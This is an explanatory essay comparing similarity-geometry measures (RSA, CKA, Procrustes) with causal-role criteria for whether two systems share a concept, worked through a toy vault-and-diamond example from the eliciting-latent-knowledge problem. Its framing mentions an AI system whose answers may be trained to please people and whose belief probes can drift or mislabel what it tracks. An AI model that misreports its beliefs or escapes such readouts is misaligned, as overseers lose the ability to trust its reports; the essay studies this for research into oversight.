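# Similarity geometry and causal role as criteria for shared concepts

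## Two ways to say that two systems share a concept

Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning compare the internal states of two systems to find out whether the systems share a concept. The systems may be two people, two artificial neural networks, or a person and a network. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *representational alignment* for the extent to which these internal states agree, and notes that it is also called conceptual alignment. On one criterion, two systems share a concept when their internal states have the same pattern of similarities. On another, they share it when some part of each system plays the same causal role in producing behaviour. A pair of systems can meet one criterion and fail the other.

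This matters in practice because a trained network may contain the answer to a question that its users care about and cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People then pick the actions whose predicted footage looks good. But some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to infer that the tampering occurs. So it probably contains the information the owner wants, even though the footage doesn't show it.

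*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as designing training that yields a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the most common approach as some variation on asking the model what it thinks. But the model's answer is another output, and training may have shaped it to please the listener. The alternative is to examine the model's internal state, which requires knowing which part of that state, if any, is our concept of the diamond being in the vault.

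### What there is to look at

A neural network computes in stages, called *layers*. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a numerical value, its *activation*, for a given input. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis for each unit. That vector is the layer's *representation* of the input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their vectors are called hidden states. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes vision models in which two pictures of sheep are close together in this space, while a sheep and a cake are far apart.

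The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, which *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses for its proofs. The first weight matrix, W₁, determines how the network represents an input **x** by turning it into the hidden state **h** = W₁**x**. The second, W₂, determines what the network does with that representation by turning it into the output, W₂**h**.

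Concepts need not line up with single units, so researchers often look for *directions* in the space of activations. Moving along a direction raises some activations and lowers others in fixed proportion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes one technique that uses directions, called representation engineering. Researchers give a model material related to a concept such as honesty, record the activations, and find a direction that correlates with the concept. They then add or subtract that direction to alter what the model does. A *rotation* turns the whole cloud of points rigidly about the origin. It can change every activation, but it preserves the distance between any two points.

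A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. In an *intervention*, the researcher overwrites part of the network's internal state while it is running and observes the effect on the output. A *belief readout* is any procedure used to infer, from a model's internal state, what the model takes to be true. A probe whose output is labeled "the diamond is in the vault" is a belief readout, even if that label is wrong. "Takes to be true" is a loose phrase. Friedl and colleagues remark that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and for their purposes they represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world.

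The last term is *ontology identification*. An ontology here is a way of sorting the world into kinds. *Ontology*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of two English speakers, Alice and Bob, who group nearly the same objects as "chairs", which makes it easy for them to talk to and predict each other. A trained network may group things quite differently. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in a model's own way of representing the world corresponds to a human concept.

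Christiano and colleagues give a case in which the task is easy. The owner of the vault thinks of the diamond's location as a variable with a few values: inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor instead has one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The correspondence is a simple function that searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the owner's values its position falls under. Christiano and colleagues reserve the term for models that reason by inference in a probabilistic model of this kind, where the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They worry most about mismatches too messy for such a simple translation, and point out that the internals of large language models already contain much that nobody recognises.

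Other writers frame the problem as keeping an AI's goals tied to the same external facts even as its picture of the world changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of from knowing exactly what they are but being unable to find them in the agent's model of its environment. A belief readout runs into the second difficulty even if no one gives the model a goal. According to LessWrong's *ontology identification*, no general rule translates the internals of an arbitrary program that predicts a camera's signal into a statement about diamonds. We can interpret the program's final output because it has to match the camera's signal, but everything before it is unlabelled.

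### The two criteria

The criterion of *similarity geometry* counts a concept as shared when the representations of things that fall under it have the same pattern of distances, to one another and to everything else, in both systems. To test this, researchers give both systems the same inputs and measure the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs within each system. The more closely the two tables of distances match, the more the systems agree.

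The units of the two systems need not correspond one to one, or even be equal in number. Much of the criterion's appeal is that it therefore allows a comparison between a network and a brain. Two widely used scores are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA depends only on the pairwise distances within each representation, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes CKA as measuring how similarly two models arrange their stimuli "up to rotation and scale".

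The *causal role* criterion compares a single variable in each system. The variable may be one activation, a direction, or the joint state of many units. Its causal role is what sets its value and what changes downstream when that value changes. Two variables have the same causal role when the same facts about the input set them both and matching changes to them have matching effects on what the systems do next.

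Researchers usually compare the two systems through a simple causal model, such as a two-node diagram in which "diamond in the vault" determines the answer "yes" or "no". They then look for a variable in the network that behaves like the first node. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the search succeeds if intervening on the network's variable has an effect equivalent to intervening on the aligned variable in the diagram. The usual intervention is a swap. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers take the internal state that one input produced and insert it while the network processes another input.

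Both kinds of agreement come in degrees. Agreement in geometry depends on the choice of inputs and layer, while agreement in causal role depends on the researcher's hypothesis about which variable matters and on the outputs they observe. *Model Alignment Search* (2025), which compares networks by moving behavioural information from one into another, treats the similarity scores as correlational and argues that some research goals also require causal methods.

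### Two networks and one vault

The two criteria give opposite results in a small example. Let *d* be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone. Let *c* be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it does not. Networks A and B both receive *d* and *c* as inputs, and each has a hidden layer of two units whose state is (*d*, *c*). Network A outputs *d*, and network B outputs *c*.

| Situation | Hidden state in A and in B | Output of A | Output of B |
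|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera shows it | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond stolen, camera still shows one | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond in place, camera does not show it | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The four hidden states are the corners of a unit square, so four of the six distances between them are 1 (the sides) and two are √2 (the diagonals). A and B have the same hidden states, so these distances are the same in both. Any score that depends only on the hidden states will therefore show a perfect match.

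In the second situation, a thief has the diamond and the camera still shows one, so the hidden state is (0, 1), A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. If we intervene by overwriting the first coordinate with a 1, A's output changes to 1 and B's stays the same. Flipping the first coordinate from any of the other three corners also changes A's output but not B's. The first coordinate has the same cause in both networks, since *d* sets it in both, but it has effects only in A. In B it lies in what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the behavioural null space, the part of the internal activity that makes no difference to behaviour. The second coordinate lies in A's behavioural null space.

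A and B have the same W₁ but differ in W₂, which a comparison of hidden states does not use. Extending the comparison one layer, to the output, would reveal a difference in geometry, because A gives the second and fourth situations the same value, while B gives them values 1 apart. But comparing outputs is comparing behaviour, which requires no access to a network's internals. In a network with many layers, the divergence might also first appear many layers after the one being compared.

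Neither criterion depends on each unit carrying exactly one fact. If we rotate A's hidden states by 45 degrees, the first unit carries (*d* − *c*)/√2 and the second carries (*d* + *c*)/√2. All six distances are unchanged, so the match with B is still perfect. If we rotate A's output weights along with the hidden states, the network computes what it did before, and the sum of the two activations divided by √2 has the causal role of *d*. The diamond now corresponds to a direction in the hidden space instead of a single unit, so to change *d* from 0 to 1 the researcher has to raise both activations by 1/√2.

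The conclusion about B's first coordinate depends on which outputs one tests. If B had a second output, an alarm that sounds whenever the first coordinate is 0, then *d* would have effects in B too, and someone who tested only the original output would miss them.

### What hangs on the difference

The gap also occurs outside the toy case, though real networks are less tidy. Braun and colleagues prove for their two-layer linear networks that the same hidden representations can support different functions, and that different representations can produce the same function. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits and found that RSA and CKA stayed statistically unchanged when they altered how the units are organised into pathways for particular digits.

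The gap matters to anyone who hopes that more human-like representations will make a model's beliefs readable. That hope is reasonable. Lampinen and Greff collected cases in which people and vision models disagree about which of three pictures is the odd one out, and retrained models to judge similarity more as people do. The retrained models agreed with people more often, learned new categories better from a single image, and coped better when the type of image changed. Lampinen and Greff present this as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems. To read a model's beliefs this way, we would also have to infer that if it arranges the world as we do, our concepts have definite places in its space of activations, where we can look to see what it believes.

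The results on vision tasks do not establish that further step. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that similarity methods leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world, and that closer alignment of representations does not always make behaviour more aligned. Networks A and B show where the inference can fail even when all the information is present. If the owner of the vault also represents the four situations as the corners of a square, the owner's geometry matches B's perfectly. The owner's concept of the diamond's being in the vault then maps to B's first coordinate, where a probe will be right in all four situations.

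It is much less clear whether that probe has found something B *believes*. The probe works for an owner who only wants to locate the diamond, but it would mislead an owner who wants to know what B's output depends on. In the case that prompted the worry, where the thief has the diamond and the camera still shows one, the probe reads "gone" but B outputs 1, just as it does when the diamond is safe. Because B's output doesn't depend on what the probe reads, further training could let the first coordinate drift away from *d* without changing B's behaviour or lowering its score, and the owner's readout would then fail.

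## How similarity geometry is measured and what it leaves out

The idea behind the similarity criterion predates the networks it is now used on. In 1970 the psychologists Shepard and Chipman argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They were looking for a match between the relations among things in the world and the relations among their representations, which they called a *second-order isomorphism*. *The topology of representational geometry* uses the same term for the central comparison in RSA.

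### Churchland's spaces and Fodor and Lepore's objection

The philosopher Paul Churchland made the idea into an account of meaning, which his critics called state-space semantics. It treats a concept as a position in a space of activations, and the closer two positions are, the more similar the concepts are in meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the account presupposes the sameness of meaning it should explain. To compare your concept of a dog with mine by position, we first have to know that both positions lie in the same space, with the same dimensions, and that requires knowing whether a dimension of your space means the same as a dimension of mine.

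Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we don't need to compare the dimensions. If meaning depends on closeness in the space, then points in two spaces represent the same thing exactly when they stand in the same distance relations, and we can check that without interpreting any axis. They trained small networks, each with three hidden units, to sort 627 colour samples into five colour categories. Different networks received the samples in different numerical codes, like species with different eyes. They then correlated the distances between hidden states across networks. The correlations were above 0.87 for networks with the same input code and above 0.8 for networks with three different codes.

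Part of that agreement was already in the inputs. Two of the three codes had almost perfectly correlated distances before any training, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6. The fourth code is a better test. It simply numbered the samples, and its distances were almost uncorrelated with the others, yet the hidden states of networks trained on it agreed with the rest only somewhat less well. (The samples were in order of colour, so their numbers did carry some information about the category.)

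Fodor and Lepore (1999) objected in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that Churchland had given no argument that a method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes also matches meanings. They pointed out that the axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties that a thinker takes things to have. They also imagined two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, although one thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The two agree on every dimension they share, but it is doubtful that they have the same concept of a rock.

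The rock example seems less damaging than Fodor and Lepore took it to be. Adding turtles to the test inputs would reveal that the distance from rock to turtle differs between the two people, so the example shows that the choice of inputs matters. Fodor and Lepore's complaint about the missing argument is harder to answer. Laakso and Cottrell reply that if distances carry meaning, then we can compare meanings. Their experiment shows that the distances can be compared and often agree, but it doesn't show that they carry meaning.

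### Three scores, step by step

Many measures now quantify this agreement. Three of them illustrate most of the issues, and all three start from the same kind of table. The researcher presents *n* inputs to a network and records the activations at one layer in a table X, with one row per input and one column per unit. A second network gives a table Y, with the same inputs in the same order but possibly a different number of columns. For network A in the vault example, the rows of X are (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0).

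*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) first computes the distance between every pair of rows within each table. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the resulting matrix as square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so *n* inputs give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate distances. RSA then correlates the distances from X with those from Y, giving a score from −1 to 1. Laakso and Cottrell used the ordinary correlation, while neuroimaging studies commonly use Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the distances. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which introduced the method to neuroscience, addressed the difficulty of matching the units of a model to the channels of a brain recording. Correlating the two matrices makes this matching unnecessary, which *Representational geometry* calls the "representational dissimilarity trick".

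*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes as the de facto standard in machine learning, uses dot products instead of distances. The researcher subtracts each column's mean, so that the cloud of points is centred on the origin, and then computes K = XXᵀ, whose entry K*ᵢⱼ* is the dot product of rows *i* and *j*. The second network gives L = YYᵀ in the same way. The score, in the form given by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

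CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / (√Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² · √Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²),

where every sum runs over all pairs *i*, *j*. If we read each matrix as one long list of numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It runs from 0, when no unit of one network correlates with any unit of the other, to 1, when the two matrices are proportional. Appendix B of *RL's Razor* (2025) also gives a local variant, which counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks.

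*Procrustes distance* works on the clouds directly. After centring both, the researcher rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports the gap that remains:

P = min over R of ‖X − YR‖,

where R ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one network has fewer units, columns of zeros make up the difference. A perfect match gives 0. There is no upper limit unless the researcher first scales each cloud to size 1, in which case the largest possible distance is √2.

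### What rotation and stretching do to the scores

The matrix K is the same for network A and for a copy whose hidden states we have rotated by 45 degrees. These are the centred states of both:

| Situation (*d*, *c*) | Network A | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (0, 1/√2) |
| (0, 1) | (−½, ½) | (−1/√2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (½, −½) | (1/√2, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (−½, −½) | (0, −1/√2) |

No state has kept its coordinates. But the dot products within either column of states give the same similarity matrix:

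| | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 1)** | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| **(0, 1)** | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| **(1, 0)** | 0 | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| **(0, 0)** | −½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The general proof takes two lines. For any rotation or reflection R, RRᵀ is the identity matrix.

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ = K.

The squared distance between rows *i* and *j* is K*ᵢᵢ* + K*ⱼⱼ* − 2K*ᵢⱼ*, so the distances stay the same too.

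The proof covers RSA only if the researcher uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Some studies use 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns instead. That correlation depends on each pattern's mean over the units, which a rotation can change.

Stretching has a different effect. Suppose we triple *d* in the hidden layer, so that A's square becomes a rectangle. The following table shows how the scores respond to this and other changes, and includes two scores that don't use a similarity matrix. *Linear regression* predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the other's units, and its score is the share of variance explained. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each network's units, that correlate best with each other, then the next-best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Its score is the average of the squared correlations.

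| Score | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | A against its copy with *d* tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, ordinary correlation) | same | same | can change | 0.56 |
| Linear CKA | same | same | can change | 0.78 |
| Procrustes distance, raw | same | changes | can change | 2 |
| Procrustes distance, clouds scaled to size 1 | same | same | can change | 0.46 |
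| Linear regression | same | same | same for the predicting network only | 1 |
| CCA | same | same | same | 1 |

Kornblith and colleagues argue against similarity scores that, like CCA, are unchanged by any invertible linear map of the hidden states. The case for such scores is that the network's output also stays the same if the inverse map is applied to the next layer's weights. But in the vault example, suppose two networks each have at least four hidden units, and the four situations produce four linearly independent hidden states in each network. Some invertible linear map then carries the first network's states exactly onto the second's, whatever the networks have learned, so these scores can't distinguish them. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs, and note that some image networks have layers with more units than there are training images. They add that training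 by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, and that the directions of greatest variation tend to be similar across networks trained from different random starts, but CCA discards this similarity.

Rotations and reflections are also the only changes that preserve every dot product, so any other change alters the matrix, even if it doesn't affect what the network can do. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example of such a change in a very simple model. Four units respond to points on a circle, each most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the preferred directions lie 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferred directions together makes no difference to any task that treats all directions alike, since a linear readout can recover the point exactly at every angle. But it can change the dot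 products between four test points 90 degrees apart. When the preferred directions coincide with the test points, each point activates one unit and the dot product of any two points' representations is 0. When the preferred directions fall halfway between the test points, neighbouring points have a dot product of ½. Linear CKA between the two arrangements is about 0.82 on those four points.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell steeply as the offset between their preferred directions grew (correlation −0.91), but a network's reconstruction error had no clear relation to its offset (correlation 0.03). The effect weakens when many broadly tuned units cover the circle, and their result that the networks are functionally equivalent applies only to tasks that respect the symmetry.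 Within those limits, a low CKA score is poor evidence that two networks differ in what they can do.

### The weights that read the state

Even a high score doesn't reflect the output weights W₂, as networks A and B showed. Setting these weights to (0, 0) makes a network output 0 in every situation, but the hidden layer still matches A's perfectly on all six scores in the table.

Fodor and Lepore came close to this point in 1999, when they imagined a small group of neurons in which a certain pattern of activity has the function of causing an animal to flee. Suppose those neurons are put into a larger brain with their connections to one another intact. The same pattern can occur there, but nothing guarantees that it causes flight or has any function at all, because that depends on what else the neurons connect to. Fodor and Lepore concluded that brain states belong to types because of their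 function, and that matching positions in neural space doesn't preserve function. Testing more inputs removes the problem in the rock example but not in this one, because the hidden states could agree on every possible input and the animal might still not flee.

The scores still carry some information about function, and Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) specify what kind in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start from the common assumption in neuroscience that whatever a weighted sum of activations can recover from one stage of a system is readily available to the next stage.

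A *task* is a list *z* of target numbers, one for each input, such as 1 wherever the diamond is in the vault and 0 elsewhere. Each network is given the linear readout that lines up best with *z*, subject to a penalty on the squared size of its weights. For the first network, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀ*z*, so the readout's values on the *n* inputs are proportional to XXᵀ*z* = K*z*. For the second network, the values are proportional to L*z*. The agreement between the two readouts on this task is their dot product, *z*ᵀKL*z*. Averaged over tasks whose targets have variance 1 and are uncorrelated from one input to another, this becomes Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ*, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the square root of the product of each network's average agreement with itself gives CKA.

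Linear CKA is the average agreement between the best linear decoders for two networks. This result depends on the centring, the linear form of the readout and the choice of penalty. Penalising the readout's activity instead of its weights gives CCA, provided the networks have equal numbers of units and no redundant ones. The link between decoder agreement and Procrustes distance is looser. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance, suitably normalised, guarantees that the decoders disagree little on average, but that the converse can fail when the two similarity matrices differ in many directions at once.

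The condition on the tasks is strong, because uncorrelated targets of equal variance give the same weight to every way of assigning numbers to inputs. A meaningless labelling of the situations therefore counts as much as "the diamond is in the vault". With only four situations, the average reduces to four tasks: a constant, the value of *d*, the value of *c*, and whether *d* and *c* are equal. Linear readouts recover *d* and *c* perfectly from A's hidden layer and nothing of the other two, and the same is true of B. The CKA of 1 correctly reflects this match. A new readout for the diamond trained on A's hidden layer will work just as well on B's.

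Reading scores below 1 in the same way takes some care. The copy with *d* tripled scores 0.78 against A, although both facts remain perfectly decodable from both networks. Because of the penalty on weights, the best readout from the stretched copy responds nine times as strongly to *d* as to *c*, while the best readout from A responds equally to both. CKA counts this difference as disagreement.

Two networks can also have a high average similarity but differ on the one task that matters. Suppose each network encodes 100 uncorrelated facts of equal variance, and they share 99 of them. Their CKA is 0.99. If the remaining fact is whether the diamond is in the vault for the first network and the humidity for the second, then the second network has no information about the diamond.

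One remedy Harvey and colleagues mention is to fix *z* in advance to the task one cares about. That would expose the missing diamond in the example of the 100 facts, but it wouldn't separate A from B, because the best readout for *d* performs perfectly on both. The researcher fits that readout to the task after training, without using B's own output weights. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes the positive claim in similar terms, stating that once the noise is the same in every direction, the full distance matrix captures the information available in *any* linear projection. B's output is one of those projections, and the matrix doesn't show which one.

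### Matching without labels

The methods described so far assume that the researcher knows which input produced which state. Laakso and Cottrell make this assumption explicit by labeling each point with the stimulus that produced it. Without labels, the researcher has two clouds of points and must find the pairing that makes the distances within one match the distances within the other. Anyone trying to find human concepts in a network by their position alone faces this kind of task.

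Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review attempts to match a vision model to a language model with no paired examples, some of which have succeeded. In a test with ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues tried every possible pairing and matched up to 100 per cent of the classes correctly. A classifier built on a faster search reached 51.1 per cent accuracy on a standard set of ten image categories, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Ramidi and Scharp hold that a vector's meaning lies entirely in its relations to the other vectors, and these results fit that view.

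The vault shows that relations alone are not enough. If we exchange *d* and *c* in every situation, the states (0, 1) and (1, 0) trade places, (1, 1) and (0, 0) stay where they are, and all six distances remain the same. Of the 24 ways to pair the corners of one square with the corners of another, eight preserve every distance, and only one of those eight is correct. Four of those eight match the diamond axis to the camera axis. A researcher who picked one of these four could label a direction "the diamond is in the vault" when it tracks the camera, and no measurement of distance would reveal the mistake.

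In the terms that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth use, the exchange acts on the hidden states as a reflection, so the similarity matrix doesn't change, even though the owner of the vault wants to know the difference between the two axes. Their circle had the opposite problem, because the matrix changed when nothing important had.

Real data are rarely as regular as a square, which makes representations easier to match. If both networks represent *d* as the longer side of a rectangle, the axes can no longer be swapped, although "in the vault" and "gone" still can. Labels also help. In a simulation of early word learning that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Aho and colleagues used known word-image pairs to match two new words to two new images. The matches were correct about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83.

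In the vault, though, it matters which situations have labels. Suppose the owner labels the ordinary one, where the diamond is in place and the camera shows it. The opposite corner of the square must then be the situation where the diamond is gone and the camera doesn't show it, but the other two corners are equally far from the labelled one and can still be swapped. Labelling the opposite corner as well adds nothing. To tell the axes apart, the owner needs to label a situation where the diamond is there but the camera doesn't show it, or where the camera shows it but it is gone. The owner can't label the second, which is a successful theft with faked footage, but can stage the first by covering the camera while someone stands in the vault and looks at the diamond.

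## How geometry can change while behaviour stays the same

Networks A and B have the same hidden states but behave differently. Conversely, two networks can give the same output for every input while their hidden states have quite different similarity geometries. Together, these cases are a *double dissociation* between representation and function, meaning that neither determines the other. For networks without nonlinear steps, the second case can be proved in one line of algebra.

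### Undoing a change in the next layer

Take the two-layer linear network, whose output is W₂W₁**x**, and any invertible matrix Q. Replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)**x** = W₂W₁**x**.

So this is a *function-preserving change*: it alters the network's internal activations and leaves its input-output behaviour as it was, even for inputs that never occurred in training. Braun and colleagues call it a Q-transformation. If the rows of X are the old hidden states, the new ones are the rows of XQᵀ, and the similarity matrix changes from XXᵀ to

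(XQᵀ)(XQᵀ)ᵀ = XQᵀQXᵀ.

Rotations and reflections do not change this matrix. Every other Q changes it if the hidden states vary in every direction of the hidden space.

In the vault example, let Q triple the second coordinate. Network A becomes a network A′ with hidden state (*d*, 3*c*). A's output weights are (1, 0), and multiplying them by Q⁻¹ gives (1, 0) again, so A′ still outputs *d*. These are the squared distances between hidden states:

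| Situations that differ in | A | B | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* only (two pairs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* only (two pairs) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| both (two pairs) | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| **Pearson correlation with A** | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |

Anyone who used these scores to find the network most like A would choose B over A′, even though only A′ behaves the same as A in every situation.

### Which solutions have a geometry of their own

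Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks. They derived equations that describe every choice of weights with the lowest possible error on a given training set. The only restriction on the architecture is that the hidden layer must be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They distinguish four classes of solution by what else the weights minimise. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

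| Class | What the weights minimise besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | the size of the overall map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | the size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | the size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | unique |

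To illustrate "almost arbitrary", Braun and colleagues chose a solution to a task in which a network assigns items to places in a hierarchy. The solution's hidden states, plotted as points, form an elephant. In the last two classes, minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions, the training data fix the hidden states up to a rotation or reflection. The matrix of a minimum representation-norm solution follows the hierarchy, so items close together in the hierarchy have similar representations. The matrix of a minimum weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. So two networks that compute the same function can have different geometries even when each geometry is uniquely determined within its class, unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

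Network A belongs to neither of the last two classes. Its weights have a total size of 3, and those of A′ total 11. The minimum is 2, which a network reaches by leaving the camera out of its hidden layer and passing on only *d*. Trimming B in the same way leaves a hidden layer that carries only *c*. The squared distances in these two trimmed networks correlate at −0.5, and their linear CKA is 0. So if we knew that both networks had minimal weights, we could use similarity geometry to tell A from B.

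Without that knowledge, the usual comparisons become unreliable. Braun and colleagues randomly varied networks' weights among the solutions to a task, which changed the hidden states but not the output. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever either network was a least-squares solution, whether or not the two computed the same function. The scores stayed constant when both were minimum-norm solutions. Linear regression scores depended mainly on each network's class of solution, and were on average only slightly higher when the networks computed the same function.

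They also fitted a linear decoder to the hidden states at the start of a walk, and its error rose quickly while the network's output stayed the same. So further training can make a belief probe fail even when the probe decodes something the output depends on.

### Extra features in nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear step to each hidden unit, often the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A general Q then no longer preserves the network's behaviour, because it mixes the units before the nonlinear step and the next layer can't unmix them afterwards. Many other transformations still preserve it.

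Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its activations on 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The optimisation preserved only the predicted digit for each training image. The altered network may therefore assign different confidences or classify new images differently, so this result is weaker than the algebra for linear networks. In a stricter test, they used only changes that preserve the entire input-output map, which could also produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task.

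Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue changes of this strict kind for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They prove that all the changes in their catalogue affect the hidden activations through three operations and their inverses:

- *Addition* puts in new units whose output weights are 0, or a group of new units whose effects on the output cancel.
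- *Duplication* copies a unit and divides its output weights among the copies.
- *Scaling* multiplies a unit's input weights by a positive number and divides its output weights by the same number. This works for ReLU because tripling the input to a ReLU unit triples its activation.

The similarity matrix is the sum of one table per unit. Each entry in a unit's table is the product of the unit's activations on two inputs. Duplicating a unit therefore doubles its contribution, tripling its activations multiplies its contribution by nine, and an added unit contributes even if it has no effect on the output. Theiss and colleagues call the part of the matrix that comes from features needed to compute the function *essential* and the rest *auxiliary*. In network A, *d* supplies the essential part and *c* the auxiliary part, which A′ multiplies by nine.

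Adding a hidden unit can change the geometry more than scaling can. Suppose the nonlinear step is the absolute value, which leaves *d* and *c* as they are, and give A a third hidden unit with activation 2|*d* − *c*| and output weight 0. The squared distance between situations that differ in one fact rises from 1 to 5, while the squared distance between those that differ in both stays at 2. A behaves as before because the new unit doesn't affect its output, but the order of its distances is reversed, and their correlation with the original distances is −1.

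Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units each on the XOR task, which asks whether two inputs, each −1 or +1, have different signs. The 296 networks that reached a negligible error fell into six types, which form two families. In one family the output depends only on the difference between the two inputs, and in the other only on their sum. Both families answer correctly on all four inputs, but they give different outputs elsewhere, and similarity matrices from opposite families are almost uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues then took a network from one family and added two scaled-up copies of a single feature from the other, neither of which affected the output. The network still computed exactly the same function, but its similarity matrix moved close to that of the opposite family.

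A wider hidden layer has more room for such features. Theiss and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the range of scores attainable with a fixed function grows with width until it reaches a limit, which is the same for every function. When the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, as is usual with images, the range at that limit is generally as wide as possible. Any function can then be computed by networks whose similarity matrices have almost perfect positive or almost perfect negative correlations with a given brain recording. For 100 test images, 4,949 hidden units more than the minimum are enough.

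### What might restore a unique geometry

These results show which networks are possible, but training may rarely produce the ones with unusual geometries. Laakso and Cottrell's colour-sorting networks, for example, developed similar geometries although nothing required them to. Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would explain such similarity. Good performance on new data doesn't explain it, because a network can perform well with almost any geometry. Neither does robustness to input noise, which selects the least-squares solutions.

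Robustness to noise in the *weights* does better. A small error in an output weight reaches the output multiplied by the hidden activation that the weight reads, and an error in an input weight reaches it multiplied by the output weights. With noise variances suitably scaled, the expected loss is therefore a constant plus a multiple of

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where H is the table of hidden activations. This is the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so under weight noise they are the best solutions, and they have a unique similarity matrix. In network A, noise in the second output weight would let the camera leak into the answer. In A′ the leak would be three times as large, and the trimmed network has nothing to leak. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on digits from eight random starts. Networks with added or scaled units lost accuracy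 faster under weight noise than the originals did, though duplicated units helped somewhat because the noise averaged out across copies.

Theiss and colleagues prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks. Among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest weights have no auxiliary part in their similarity matrix, and essential features count more in the matrix the more they contribute to the output. This holds only if the hidden layer is wide enough. For the matrix to be unique, there must also be only one way to divide the computation between ReLU units that have the same threshold but respond on opposite sides of it. All six types of XOR solution meet these conditions, so the matrix stays the same as the hidden layer widens, although wider layers allow more ways to distort it.

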